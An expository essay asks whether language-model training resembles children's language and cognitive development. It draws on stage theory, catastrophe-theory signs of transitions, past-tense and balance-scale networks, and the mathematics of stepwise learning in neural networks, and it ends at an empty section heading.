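# Whether language model training resembles child development

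## What a developmental stage is and how a language model is trained

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words that might come next in a text. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing, and some of its abilities appear early in training while others appear late. Children also learn language in a rough order, from the melody of speech to clauses nested inside other clauses. Some researchers describe both processes as development in stages, and a few have compared them to see whether the order is the same and whether it has similar causes.

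*Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) gives a practical reason for comparing networks with children. A researcher can test a network at any point in its training, with any number of sentences, without affecting what it learns, which is impossible with a toddler. If networks learned language along the same path as children, researchers could use them to study that path much more closely, and perhaps the principles behind it.

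But the comparison depends heavily on what "stage" means. Psychologists have argued about the word for decades, and many of them doubt that children go through stages in the strong sense. So we first need to establish what happens to a model during training, and what would have to be true of a child or a model for "stage" to be the right word.

### How training works

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes the standard way to train a language model. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("preposterous" might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous"). At each token, the network predicts the next one by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. (A second family of models instead fills in blanks in the middle of a text.) The network's outputs depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Even a small model usually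 has about a hundred million weights.

The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. To improve them, the training program takes a batch of text, reads off the probability that the network gave to each token that actually came next, and converts it into surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(next token | the text before it)

A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. Low surprisal means a good prediction. The average over the batch is the loss. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the program moves every weight a little way downhill:

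new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss for that weight)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that controls the size of the move. Each round is a training step, and the procedure is called gradient descent. Chang and Bergen wrote in 2023 that models usually train for 100,000 to a million steps, with 100,000 to 4 million tokens in each. This long first phase is called pretraining. Chat assistants are then trained further on instructions and human preferences, but the comparison with children is mostly about pretraining.

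Evanson and colleagues trained small models with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a surprisal of about 15.6 bits per token. By the end of training, the models' average surprisal was 4.8 bits, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. Training has no separate targets for grammar, facts or reasoning, so any order in which abilities appear is a side effect of reducing average surprisal on the particular text used.

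Researchers follow training by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through. Each run has a seed, a random starting point that fixes the initial weights and often the order of the text. Two runs that differ only in seed can differ in what they learn and when, so researchers also need to know how much of what they observe is due to chance. Evanson and colleagues therefore trained the same model from 48 different seeds and tested each run every 100 steps, or roughly every 800,000 tokens at their settings.

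### How to test a half-trained model

An early checkpoint cannot answer questions or follow instructions, so researchers look directly at the probabilities it assigns. For single words, they use surprisal. In an invented example, an early checkpoint gives "mouse" a probability of 1 in 4,096 after "The cat chased the", and a later one gives it 1 in 8. The surprisal of "mouse" has fallen from 12 bits to 3. Tracking it across all the checkpoints gives a learning curve for that word in that context.

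Researchers usually test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, so that one is correct and the other is not. Chang and Bergen give the example of "the boy eats" and "the boy eat". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, even when both are improbable. A test has hundreds or thousands of these pairs, and guessing gets 50% of them right.

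A model can pass without having learned the rule. A program that only counted which words tend to follow "boy" would also do well on that pair. Harder pairs, such as "the cat of the ladies is hungry" and "the cat of the ladies are hungry", put a noun that differs in number from the subject just before the verb. A result often deserves more weight if the test included such pairs.

### What children learn, and when

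According to a summary by Evanson and colleagues, infants in their first year learn the contours of prosody (the rhythm and pitch of speech), then the sound categories of their language, then some frequent words. They then begin to produce simple sentences such as "The boy sang" at about 12 months, questions such as "What sound does a cow make?" at about 30 months, and nested structures such as "The boy that I saw sang" at about 42 months. Some children are slower than others, but the order is the same. The study behind these ages recorded Hebrew-speaking children who were all at least 18 months old, so the 12-month figure is best treated as rough.

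The evidence is more limited than the list suggests. Babies cannot judge sentences, so experimenters measure how long they look or how fast they suck when something unexpected happens. With older children, researchers record speech at home and note which structures occur. Researchers credit a child with a structure when the child uses it unprompted, but they credit a model when it prefers one of two sentences that a researcher has written. "Learned" therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing for a child at 30 months as for a model at step 5,000.

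Kennington (2026) points out in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that children learn speech or sign first and understand words well before anyone teaches them to read. This period of childhood has no counterpart in a model trained on text. The model never has to find words in a stream of sound, because software has already split its text into words and parts of words.

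### What psychologists have asked of a stage

Stage theories hold that children's thinking develops through sudden, qualitative changes rather than gradual, quantitative ones. The textbook chapter *Does Cognitive Development Progress Through Distinct Stages?* illustrates the difference with a ladybug larva, which turns into a different sort of creature, and a pine tree, which gets a little wider each year.

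The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed the most famous of these theories, which divides mental development into sensorimotor, preoperational, concrete-operational and formal-operational stages. In his best-known task, which tests conservation, an experimenter shows a child two equal balls of clay, rolls one into a sausage, and asks whether both still have the same amount. Piaget took the right answer, which children typically first give at age six or seven, as a sign of concrete-operational thought.

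Piaget proposed five criteria to show that his stages were real and not arbitrary cuts in a continuous process, which Brainerd (1978) reviews in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*. The behaviours must appear in the same order in every environment, though the ages may vary (invariant sequence). Each stage must have its own, qualitatively different organisation of thought (cognitive structure). Each must incorporate the stage before it (integration), and must both complete its own skills and prepare the next ones (consolidation). Development must pass through plateaus, each more stable than the last (equilibration).

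Brainerd accepted Piaget's stages as descriptions but objected when people used them as explanations. If a mother asks why her son sucks his thumb and hears that he is in the oral stage, she has learned nothing, unless someone can measure the cause of that stage separately from the thumb-sucking. Biologists had done this for salamander embryos by tying stages of movement to events in the nervous system that they could observe independently, but nobody had done it for Piaget's stages.

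Brainerd's objection to the fixed order matters most for language models. No child in any culture multiplies before learning to add, and no research is needed to establish this, because multiplication is repeated addition and any valid test of multiplication also tests addition. Brainerd calls this a measurement sequence because the later skill includes the earlier one, which builds the order into the tests. He argued that many of Piaget's sequences were of this type, as the psychologists John Flavell and Joachim Wohlwill had noticed before him. The same objection applied to integration and consolidation, which led to the same predictions about order. It also applies to language models. A model that gets the verb right across a nested clause must be able to make verbs agree with their subjects, so finding that the simpler ability came first is not a discovery.

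Brainerd thought only equilibration made a useful prediction, which was that the skills of a stage would all appear in a burst, with quiet periods before and after. Such a burst would reasonably suggest a common cause, as the growth spurt at puberty does. But the data contradicted the prediction. Children began to conserve number and length early, quantity later and area very late. Some supposedly concrete-operational skills, such as putting things in order, appeared before the stage should have begun, and others only after it should have ended. Reviews by Flavell and others had concluded that development was smooth and gradual.

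In *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children* (1984), Fischer and Bullock wrote that children do not develop in stages "as traditionally defined". They argued that change is gradual, that its speed varies between domains, and that children differ in how they develop. But they kept a weaker version of the stage idea. Within one domain, abilities develop in an orderly sequence. For example, children understand that reshaping a piece of clay doesn't change its amount before they understand that its weight stays the same, and they understand this about weight before volume. There also seem to be periods of faster, broader reorganisation, starting at around ages 4, 6 to 7, 10 to 12 and 14 to 16.

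Fischer and Bullock also pointed out that whether an order is universal depends partly on how coarsely someone describes the steps. In pretend play, a boy might first master the role of father, then add mother, then have the two interact, while a girl might start with mother and add father. Their sequences differ in detail but are the same when described as "one role, two roles, two roles together". "Grammar before reasoning" is a very coarse description of this kind.

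The debate was never fully settled. Flavell himself listed reasons to expect uneven development, such as differences in a child's aptitudes and experience, but also reasons to expect some unity, such as a general limit on how much information a child can process. He thought development might look more stage-like than many believed, if researchers knew where to look. Morris and Thompson (2016), developmental researchers writing for educators, called the fixed progression of stages a persistent myth.

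Robert Siegler, another developmental psychologist, proposed that children's thinking develops in overlapping waves. A child has several ways of solving a problem at once, and may count up to the answer of a sum on one trial and recall it from memory on the next. With age, the child uses the better methods more often and the poorer ones less, and picks up new ones. In a passage from his book *Emerging Minds* that Time quotes, Siegler compares the traditional view to a staircase, in which a child thinks in one way for a long time and then suddenly shifts to another. His evidence came from watching individual children very closely while they were learning. *Learning in Waves*, in Science News, reports his view that the staircase pattern disappears when children are observed this closely.

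### Telling a jump from an acceleration

If a real transition did occur, how would anyone recognise it? A steep curve is weak evidence. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, looked for something stronger in catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems in which a smooth change in the causes can produce a jump in the result. Their basic model, the cusp, has a behaviour Z (say, a conservation score) and two control variables, X and Y. The behaviour settles at a value that satisfies

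Z³ − YZ − X = 0

When Y is negative, each X allows only one Z, and Z climbs smoothly as X rises. When Y is positive, there is a range of X with three solutions, two of them stable and the one in between unstable. Take Y = 3 and raise X slowly from −3. Z creeps up along the low solution until X reaches 2, at which point Z is −1. There the low solution vanishes and Z leaps to 2. If X then falls again, Z stays high until X reaches −2, and only there does it drop, from 1 to −2. (This assumes a system that stays where it is until its resting place disappears. Some systems switch sooner.)

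The mathematics yields eight signs of a transition. Five of them belong to the region where two stable states exist:

- a sudden jump;
- scores in two separate clusters;
- a middle range where no stable state exists;
- different switching points on the way up and on the way down;
- large differences in outcome from tiny differences at the start.

The other three can appear before the jump and so give warning of it: the system reacts more strongly to disturbances, takes longer to settle after them, and becomes more variable.

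No single sign is enough, because a continuous process can also speed up sharply, and then most children will again score either low or high, with few in between. Van der Maas and Molenaar count only the full pattern as strong evidence of a jump. They also require that the causes change smoothly, so a leap in a child's arithmetic in the month she starts school would not qualify, because it came from outside.

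Van der Maas and Molenaar's best example of clustering is an older set of conservation scores from 560 children aged four to eight, which fall into two clear groups. Peter Bentler, who collected the scores, had read them as evidence against stages because he expected a third cluster of children in transition. Van der Maas and Molenaar replied that a jump has no stable middle state, so there should be no third cluster. That seems right, but each child was tested only once, so the scores alone can't rule out a rapid acceleration rather than a jump. They also don't contradict Brainerd, because the skills of a whole stage may develop over years even if each skill arrives quickly.

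None of the eight signs is unique to children. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar applied tests from the same theory to a small neural network that learned to solve balance-scale problems (*On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*).

How often researchers measure development matters as much as which signs they look for. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) started with daily records of 32 motor skills over infants' first 18 months, then deleted days to imitate a researcher who visits every 2 to 31 days. With gaps of more than a week, the records became much less accurate. One infant had switched between standing and not standing 21 times over several weeks, but monthly visits would have shown a single change. Sparse measurement can also make sudden growth look gradual. Daily measurements show infants growing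 in bursts of up to 1.65 cm, separated by days or weeks without growth, while yearly measurements give the smooth curve on a doctor's chart. Widely spaced checkpoints of a language model can likewise make repeated switching look like a single step, or sudden change look gradual.

### Five tests

"Models develop like children" bundles together several claims that can be true or false separately. It helps to put them as five tests.

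1. *Shared order.* Do models that differ only in seed acquire their abilities in the same order? Do models of other sizes, or with other training text? If the order varies from run to run, there is nothing stable to compare with children.
2. *Match with children.* Is the models' order the children's order? The number of abilities matters a great deal here. Two learners will agree on the order of two abilities half the time by luck and on three abilities one time in six, but on ten only once in 3.6 million. So does the coarseness of the description, for Fischer and Bullock's reason.
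3. *Sudden change.* Does an ability, or a structure inside the network, change within a small part of training? If so, is it a jump or an acceleration, and did the text or the learning rate change at that moment?
4. *Dependence.* Does the later ability need the earlier one? Order alone cannot settle this. The best evidence comes from blocking the earlier ability and watching what happens to the later one, and the two must not be related as addition is to multiplication.
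5. *Common cause.* Do the same things produce the order in both? Candidates include how often a structure occurs in the input and how complex it is, two factors that Evanson and colleagues could not pull apart in their own models. Others, such as the growth of a child's brain, have no obvious equivalent in a network whose size stays the same throughout training.

An invented example shows how much the tests' results can differ. Two learners take the same two tests of minimal pairs, one with simple sentences and one with nested clauses. Guessing scores 50%, and 75% counts as learned.

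| Learning time elapsed | Learner A: simple | Learner A: nested | Learner B: simple | Learner B: nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | 50 | 50 | 65 | 57 |
| 40% | 95 | 50 | 80 | 64 |
| 60% | 95 | 50 | 88 | 71 |
| 80% | 95 | 95 | 93 | 78 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 95 | 85 |

Both learners first pass on simple sentences at the 40% point and on nested ones at the 80% point, but they improve in different ways, which these dates alone don't show. A makes no progress on nested sentences until it has mastered simple ones, while B improves on both from the start, at different speeds. Evanson and colleagues call A's pattern sequential learning and B's parallel learning, and they note that both can reach a pass mark at the same time.

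Suppose a researcher removes simple sentences from the input of both learners. A never gets beyond guessing on nested clauses, while B still reaches 85% on schedule, so only A's later ability depended on the earlier one. Perhaps A needed what it learned from simple sentences to take nested ones apart, whereas B was slower on nested clauses only because they were rarer in its input. The table alone could not show whether the later ability depended on the earlier one, or why it came later. A's scores would also have stayed at 50% for a long time if nested clauses had not appeared in its input until late.

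## Why gradual learning can proceed in steps: theory and small simulations

Small neural networks often make almost no progress on a task for a long time and then improve quickly, even though gradient descent changes each weight only a little at a time. A few have also made mistakes that children make while learning. Researchers have argued about the reasons since 1986, when the test case was the past tense of English verbs.

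### The past-tense debate

Many English-speaking children say "went" at first, then switch to "goed", and eventually go back to "went". Psychologists call this U-shaped learning because accuracy falls before it recovers. The traditional explanation is that the child first memorises "went" as a separate word, then discovers the rule of adding "-ed" and applies it too widely, and finally learns which verbs are exceptions.

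In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland produced the same pattern in a network that contained no explicit rule. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) describes how it worked. The network received the sounds of a verb's stem and had to produce the sounds of its past tense. It represented each word as overlapping three-sound pieces, and broke these down into features such as "vowel" or "unvoiced". A single layer of weights connected the features of the stem to those of the past tense. After each verb, the training rule adjusted the weights leading to any past-tense feature the network got wrong.

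All the verbs shared these weights, so learning one verb could disturb another. A network trained on only a few irregular verbs can fit each of them separately. Training on many regular verbs then shifts the weights towards "-ed", which for a while overrides what the network had learned about "go". With further training, the network reaches weights that work for both kinds of verb.

Rumelhart and McClelland had trained their network on irregular verbs first and then added many regular ones. In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that this change in the training words had caused the network's dip. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the change by saying that irregular verbs dominate a young child's vocabulary, but Pinker and Prince cited evidence to the contrary. The ratio of regular to irregular verbs in the speech that children hear stays constant while they are learning, and the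 verbs they understand and use show no early skew towards irregulars.

Pinker and Prince also estimated that the network ranked the correct past tense first for only about 67% of verbs. Children hardly ever make some of its errors, such as "ated" for "ate" or "pang" for "pinged".

These were serious objections to the 1986 network, but another network might still relapse without any change in its training words. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman argued around 1990 that the child's pattern was more complicated than a single U. Many irregular verbs switch back and forth between the right form and the "-ed" form, each at its own pace. Their simulations used invented words of three syllables, which made the problem much easier than real English.

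Kirov and Cotterell used 4,039 real English verbs, 168 of them irregular. Their network read a stem one sound at a time and then produced the past tense the same way. They trained it on 80% of the verbs, going through the list 100 times. By the end it got 99.9% of the regular verbs and 97.6% of the irregular verbs in its training list right, as well as 98.9% of regular verbs that were not in the list. Its only mistake on new irregular verbs was to treat them as regular, as people also tend to do.

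They saw no clear overall dip, but the network went back and forth on individual verbs. For "fly", it produced "flied" on pass 6, "flew" on pass 31 and "flied" again on pass 40, then changed its answer several more times before settling on "flew" at pass 70. So relapses can happen while the training words stay the same, which answers Pinker and Prince on that point.

The network's learning only partly resembles a child's. The back-and-forth did not appear in every irregular verb, and Kirov and Cotterell make no strong claim that their network learns as a child does. With "fly", "cling" and "mislead", the network started with the regular form, whereas children start with the correct one. This may be because Kirov and Cotterell gave every verb equal weight, while in real speech many irregular verbs are far more common than regular ones. A network trained on "went" thousands of times might well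 learn it early, but their experiment doesn't show whether it would.

They also found that the network learned the past tense much faster when it practised three other verb forms as well (such as "walking" and "walks"), though its final performance was no better. Practising one skill can therefore speed up the learning of a second, even if the second would have developed without it.

### The balance-scale network

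In 1989 McClelland simulated a task much closer to Piaget's. A child sees a balance beam with weights stacked on one peg on each side, and predicts which side will go down. Siegler had found in the 1970s that children's answers fit a series of rules. The youngest children look only at the number of weights. Slightly older children also consider the distance from the centre, but only when the weights are equal. Later, children consider both, but more or less guess when the two conflict. Some people eventually multiply weight by distance.

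Suppose there are three weights on the second peg on the left and two on the fourth peg on the right. A child who looks only at weight will predict that the left side goes down. But the right side goes down, because 2 × 4 is more than 3 × 2.

McClelland's network received the weight and distance on each side, passed them through a few hidden units (units between the input and the output), and predicted the result. Its answers first matched the rule that uses only weight, then the rule that uses distance to break ties, and then the rule that considers both but has no consistent way to resolve conflicts between them. Its answers never reliably matched the multiplication rule.

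The network learned to use weight first because McClelland had included extra problems in which the distances were equal, so only weight mattered. He reasoned that children have more experience with differences in weight, which is plausible, but it means he built the order into the training problems. The plateaus are more interesting because he kept the mix of problems the same throughout. While the network's answers kept following one rule, the connections that carried distance were already growing stronger, but they changed the answers only once they were strong enough.

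It is doubtful that these were stages in the strict sense. When Raijmakers and colleagues repeated the simulation for their catastrophe-theory tests, they found that the network's learning sped up and slowed down, but they found no evidence of true jumps.

### How a smooth rule produces steps

A network simple enough to solve on paper helps show why learning would accelerate at all. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) solved one such network, a linear network with two layers, building on a solution they had worked out by 2014. The input is an item, such as a canary, and the output is a list of its properties, such as "can move" and "can fly". The two layers of weights only multiply and add. A single layer could compute everything these two can, since two multiplications in a row are equivalent to one, but it learns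 very differently.

Take a single distinction in the data, such as the one between plants and animals, and call its strength s. (Strength measures how much of the variation in the properties goes with the distinction.) The network represents it with two weights in a row, w₁ and w₂, so the strength it has learned so far is a = w₁w₂. Training should bring a up to s. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

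τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

Here τ is a time constant, which is larger when the learning rate is smaller, and s − a is the remaining error. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the error times the *other* weight, so when both weights are close to zero, both change slowly even if the error is large.

If the two weights start out equal and positive, they stay equal, so each is √a. The product rule then gives the speed at which a grows:

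τ da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because s − a is small. It is fastest halfway, which makes the curve S-shaped. Dividing by a(s − a) and integrating from the initial value a₀ gives the time needed to reach any value a:

t = (τ/2s) ln[ a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a)) ]

Stronger distinctions are learned faster because the formula divides the logarithm by s. At half strength, a = s/2, so the formula reduces to (τ/2s) ln[(s − a₀)/a₀]. With a₀ = 0.001, a strong distinction (s = 3) takes (τ/6) ln 2999, or about 1.33τ, to reach half strength, and a weak one (s = 1) takes (τ/2) ln 999, or about 3.45τ. The table also gives the times to reach 10% and 90% of full strength, and the times for a network with a single layer of weights.

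| Share of full strength | Two layers, s = 3 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, any s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97τ | 2.35τ | 0.11τ |
| 50% | 1.33τ | 3.45τ | 0.69τ |
| 90% | 1.70τ | 4.55τ | 2.30τ |

With two layers, the strong distinction reaches 90% of its full strength before the weak one reaches 10%. Very little changes between 1.70τ and 2.35τ, so learning appears as two steps with a plateau between them. With one layer, there is no second weight to slow the first, so learning is fastest at the start, and strong and weak distinctions reach half strength at the same time.

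The steps also look sharper when the weights start smaller. If a₀ is a millionth instead of a thousandth, the weak distinction takes 5.81τ to reach 10%, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.20τ. Saxe and colleagues show that with small enough starting weights, the rise can be arbitrarily short relative to the wait before it.

Only the weights changed during this training, while the data, the learning rate and the size of the network stayed the same. A learner can therefore progress in steps without any maturation. A sudden gain in a child is not in itself evidence that the brain has matured, though it may have matured as well.

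Along the S-shaped curve, the network drifts away from an unstable resting point at a = 0, speeds up, and settles at a stable one at a = s. This is not a jump in van der Maas and Molenaar's sense. That kind of jump requires two stable states, and the equation for a has only one. Something similar may have happened in the balance-scale network, which would explain why Raijmakers and colleagues found no true jumps there.

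### Why broad categories come first

In practice, s comes from the data. Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a version of their example slightly adapted to simplify the arithmetic, all four items grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals).

To calculate the strength of the distinction between animals and plants, we give the canary and the salmon a mark of +1, and the oak and the rose a mark of −1. For each property, we then add up the marks of the items that have it. The total is 0 for growing, +2 for moving, −2 for having roots, and either +1 or −1 for each of the other four properties. The squares of these totals add up to 12. Dividing by 4, the sum of the squares of the items' marks, gives 3. The strength is the square root of 3, or about 1.73.

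Now do the same for the canary against the salmon, with marks of +1 and −1, and 0 for the plants. Moving and growing cancel out, and only flying and swimming are left. Their squares add up to 2, dividing by 2 gives 1, and the strength is 1. The same sum with +1 for everything gives 2.65, the strength of what the items have in common. (Mathematicians call this procedure singular value decomposition, and the strengths singular values.)

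With these strengths and again with a₀ = 0.001, the formula gives the times at which the network reaches half strength as 1.49τ for what all the items share, 2.15τ for animals versus plants, and 3.45τ for canary versus salmon. The network learns the broad distinction before the fine one because the broad one accounts for more of the variation in the table. Saxe and colleagues show that a two-layer network must also learn broad groups before fine ones in a much larger class of data, where properties pass down a branching family tree and occasionally change on the way.

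Psychologists have reported the same progression in infants and children, and call it progressive differentiation. Children's guesses about new facts also narrow with age. If a young child hears that canaries are warm-blooded, she may assume that distant relatives are too, while an older child will assume this only of close ones. The network does this too. Early in training, it represents all items in nearly the same way, so it applies a new fact about one to most of the others.

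The theory also accounts for mistakes that nobody taught, such as some children's belief that worms have bones. In the four-item example, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly is the sum of three contributions. What all items share contributes +0.25, since one item in four flies. The animal–plant distinction adds another 0.25, because one animal in two flies. The canary–salmon distinction subtracts 0.5, which brings the total to the correct value of 0. But the network learns the positive contributions first, so the prediction climbs to about 0.38 before it falls back. The network becomes more wrong about salmon for a while because treating animals alike reduces its total error. A one-layer network never makes this mistake, since all the contributions grow in step and always cancel.

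A temporary error can also arise this way, without the change in training data that the dip in the 1986 past-tense network required.

Saxe and colleagues discuss an exception to the match with children. People learn names fastest at a middle level, so "bird" is easier than "animal" or "robin". This may be less of a conflict than it seems, because researchers usually study naming at a later age than the distinctions infants make before they can talk. But people also often learn the middle level first in experiments with invented categories, where the experimenter controls how often each name occurs. Saxe and colleagues show that the middle level can have the greatest strength if its categories are very unlike one another.

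So the theory is consistent with either order, depending on the data. To test it on children, researchers would have to measure the strengths in a child's experience and predict the order from them. That would meet Brainerd's demand for a cause that can be measured separately from the behaviour. Saxe and colleagues could do this for their network because they had designed its data, but they did not do it for children. Other theories also explain how children form categories, including one that treats learning as statistical inference over possible structures and one that compares children's concepts to scientific theories. Finding the same order in a child and a network does not show which of these mechanisms the child uses.

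The network also doesn't need to learn broad distinctions before it can learn fine ones, because each distinction's equation contains only its own strength. If we delete moving and roots from the example, the broad distinction becomes weaker, but the canary–salmon distinction still has strength 1 and still reaches the halfway point at 3.45τ. This network's scores would look like those of learner A in the previous section, which made no progress on nested sentences until it had mastered simple ones. But if an experimenter removed the network's earlier ability, it would still learn the later one just as quickly.

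### Saddles, and where the steps come from

The point a = 0 in the linear network is a saddle. The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is one setting of all the weights. At a saddle the ground is level, like the top of a mountain pass, but it slopes down in some directions. Gradient descent moves very slowly nearby because its speed is proportional to the slope. Eventually it reaches steeper ground, drops quickly, and may then come to another saddle.

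*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why many kinds of network should meet a series of these saddles. It treats a network as a collection of units, such as neurons or attention heads (the components that let a language model draw on earlier words). The best solution for a network with one unit is also a resting point, usually a saddle, in a network with a hundred units. The same is true of the best solution with two units, and so on. The large network can therefore pass through the solutions of smaller ones, and its behaviour becomes more complex as it starts using another unit.

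Paths between the saddles exist because training preserves some patterns in the weights. If two neurons have exactly the same weights, they receive the same corrections and remain identical, so together they act as one neuron. A network close to such a pattern behaves like one with fewer neurons until its small deviations from the pattern grow.

What makes one part of the network grow ahead of another depends on its design. In two-layer linear networks, the reason is the one already described, that strong distinctions in the data grow faster than weak ones. But in a simplified form of attention, known as linear self-attention, the reason lies in the random initial weights. Growth there is roughly proportional to the square of a unit's present size, so small head starts turn into large ones. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v², whose solution is

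v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t)

If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.005, then at t = 99 the first has reached 1 while the second is still below 0.01. The ratio between them has grown from 2 to more than 100.

The two explanations lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations. When they made all the strengths in the data equal, the linear network lost every plateau except the first, while the attention network kept its plateaus but they became shorter. Adding units had little effect on the linear network but shortened the attention network's plateaus, because the largest few units then start out closer in size.

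A step caused by the structure of the data might well appear in any learner with similar data, including a child. There is no such reason to expect a child to show a step that depends on which attention head happened to start out largest, even though the two kinds of step can look identical on a learning curve.

The steps aren't inevitable either. In these simulations, larger random initial weights shortened the plateaus, and with large enough weights a network generally shows no such steps. Some networks, including those whose neurons use the common tanh function, probably don't pass through the whole series of saddles even when their initial weights are small. The account of the saddles covers deep networks, but Zhang and colleagues analysed the movement between saddles only for two-layer networks with a very small learning rate. For deeper networks, they offer simulations and a conjecture.

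Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, have proved part of the story for deep networks of a widely used type. They looked at how such a network leaves the saddle at zero, where it begins if all its weights are small. On the best way out, one pattern dominates the weights of the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, it is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, which makes it at least twice as strong in layer 16. The result concerns the first escape, and a full account would also have to cover the later ones. (Singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models like these, offers a different way of describing sudden changes, which researchers have applied to language models.)

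In the linear network, no distinction depended on another, but *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) studies tasks in which the early steps make the later ones possible. Suppose a network sees 100 inputs, each +1 or −1, and has to learn the product of three of them, x₁x₂x₃. No single input or pair of inputs gives any information about the answer, so gradient descent has very little signal to follow. If the target is instead x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the network can find x₁ by itself, then x₂ given x₁, and then x₃ given both.

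Abbe and colleagues measure the difficulty of a task by its leap, the largest number of new inputs the network has to discover at once. The leap is 3 for the bare product and 1 for the sum. They conjecture that learning time grows roughly as the number of inputs raised to the power of the leap or 2, whichever is larger. If they are right, removing the two simple terms makes the complicated one about a hundred times slower to learn when there are 100 inputs, since learning time then scales as a million instead of ten thousand. They proved a version of the conjecture for one class of functions in two-layer networks, under some technical assumptions.

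Stage theorists had this sort of dependence in mind when they wrote that one stage prepares the next. It differs from Brainerd's problem of addition and multiplication because a network can in principle learn the product without the simpler terms, although doing so takes far longer.

### A small transformer

The work described so far still differs from language models, which are transformers, networks built around attention. In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland (2025) came closer by training a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It learned to predict the last word of 92 three-word sentences about eight plants and animals, such as "robin can fly". The model could never be certain of the last word because "robin can", for example, is followed equally often by "fly", "move" and "grow". Even a perfect model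 would have an uncertainty equivalent to about three equally likely endings per sentence.

The model learned in two phases. At first it used only the middle word. After "can" it predicted things that living creatures can do, with the most common ones first, regardless of whether the sentence was about a robin or an oak. This reduced the loss from predicting the wrong kind of word almost to zero. The model then began, more slowly, to use the first word.

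Jones and McClelland attribute the delay to the route the information takes. Information about the middle word reaches the output through two sets of weights, but information about the first word has to go through attention, which brings the total to four. As in the two-layer network, a longer chain of small weights takes longer to start learning. The distinctions that depend on the first word are also weaker in the data. Jones and McClelland think large language models are likely to learn in a similar way, starting with what each word implies about the next one. Researchers can check directly on saved checkpoints whether real models begin with short runs of words.

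In its second phase, the model separated plants from animals first, then trees from flowers, and finally individual trees such as the oak and the pine. It learned stronger distinctions earlier and faster, as the linear theory predicts, even though this network is not linear and trains on a different measure of error. For a while, the model's confidence that pines have leaves increased, although the pine is the only plant in the sentences without them. The model corrected this error when it began to distinguish the pine from the oak. Jones and McClelland compare the error to children attributing legs to animals that have none.

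The extension to a transformer is useful because it shows that the pattern survives some of the complications of a real language model. But it leaves out the most important complication, which is learning where to direct attention. Each sentence contained a single item, so the model did not need to learn this and hardly did. The sentences also came from a neat hierarchy that researchers had designed by hand. The study is even weaker as evidence that models resemble children. Jones and McClelland cite earlier work on children's concepts and point out the likeness, but they did not fit the model to any child's data. Both children and the model may go from broad to fine distinctions because the world has that structure. The simulation shows that this structure is enough to produce the pattern in the model, but whether it does so in children would need a separate test.

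### How many small steps can make a smooth curve

A language model's average loss usually falls smoothly during training, but the model could still be learning in steps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu, Girit and colleagues (2023) explain how. They suppose that knowledge comes in small indivisible pieces, called quanta, and that a model either has a given piece or lacks it. A piece might be a particular fact, or the skill of continuing a numbered list. Some pieces help with many more predictions than others. If we rank them by usefulness, piece number k helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. The model learns the most useful pieces first.

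Suppose α is 1 and every piece saves the same amount of loss wherever it applies. The pieces then contribute in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first piece accounts for 61% of the possible improvement and is easy to see. After ten pieces, only 5.8% remains. The hundredth piece contributes about 0.006%, far too little to see on a graph of the average loss, although the model may have acquired it just as suddenly as the first. If the time needed to learn a piece is inversely proportional to how often it is useful, piece k arrives at a time proportional to k², and the remaining loss falls roughly as one over the square root of the training time, which is a smooth curve even though each piece is learned in a step.

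Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that behaves this way. It consists of many separate puzzles, some common and some rare. In each puzzle, the network has to say whether a few chosen digits contain an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped quickly, while the average over all the puzzles declined smoothly. The evidence from real language models is less clear. As models grew larger, the loss fell abruptly on some words and gradually on others. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the gradual cases draw on several pieces of knowledge at once. That is possible, but we would also expect gradual declines if some knowledge doesn't come in pieces.

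A smooth average is therefore compatible with both sudden and gradual learning, and researchers have to follow individual abilities to tell them apart. The simplest form of the model also treats the pieces as independent. It predicts that a network will learn common skills before rare ones, but it does not account for a skill that can be learned only after another.

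## The order in which models learn word statistics and grammar

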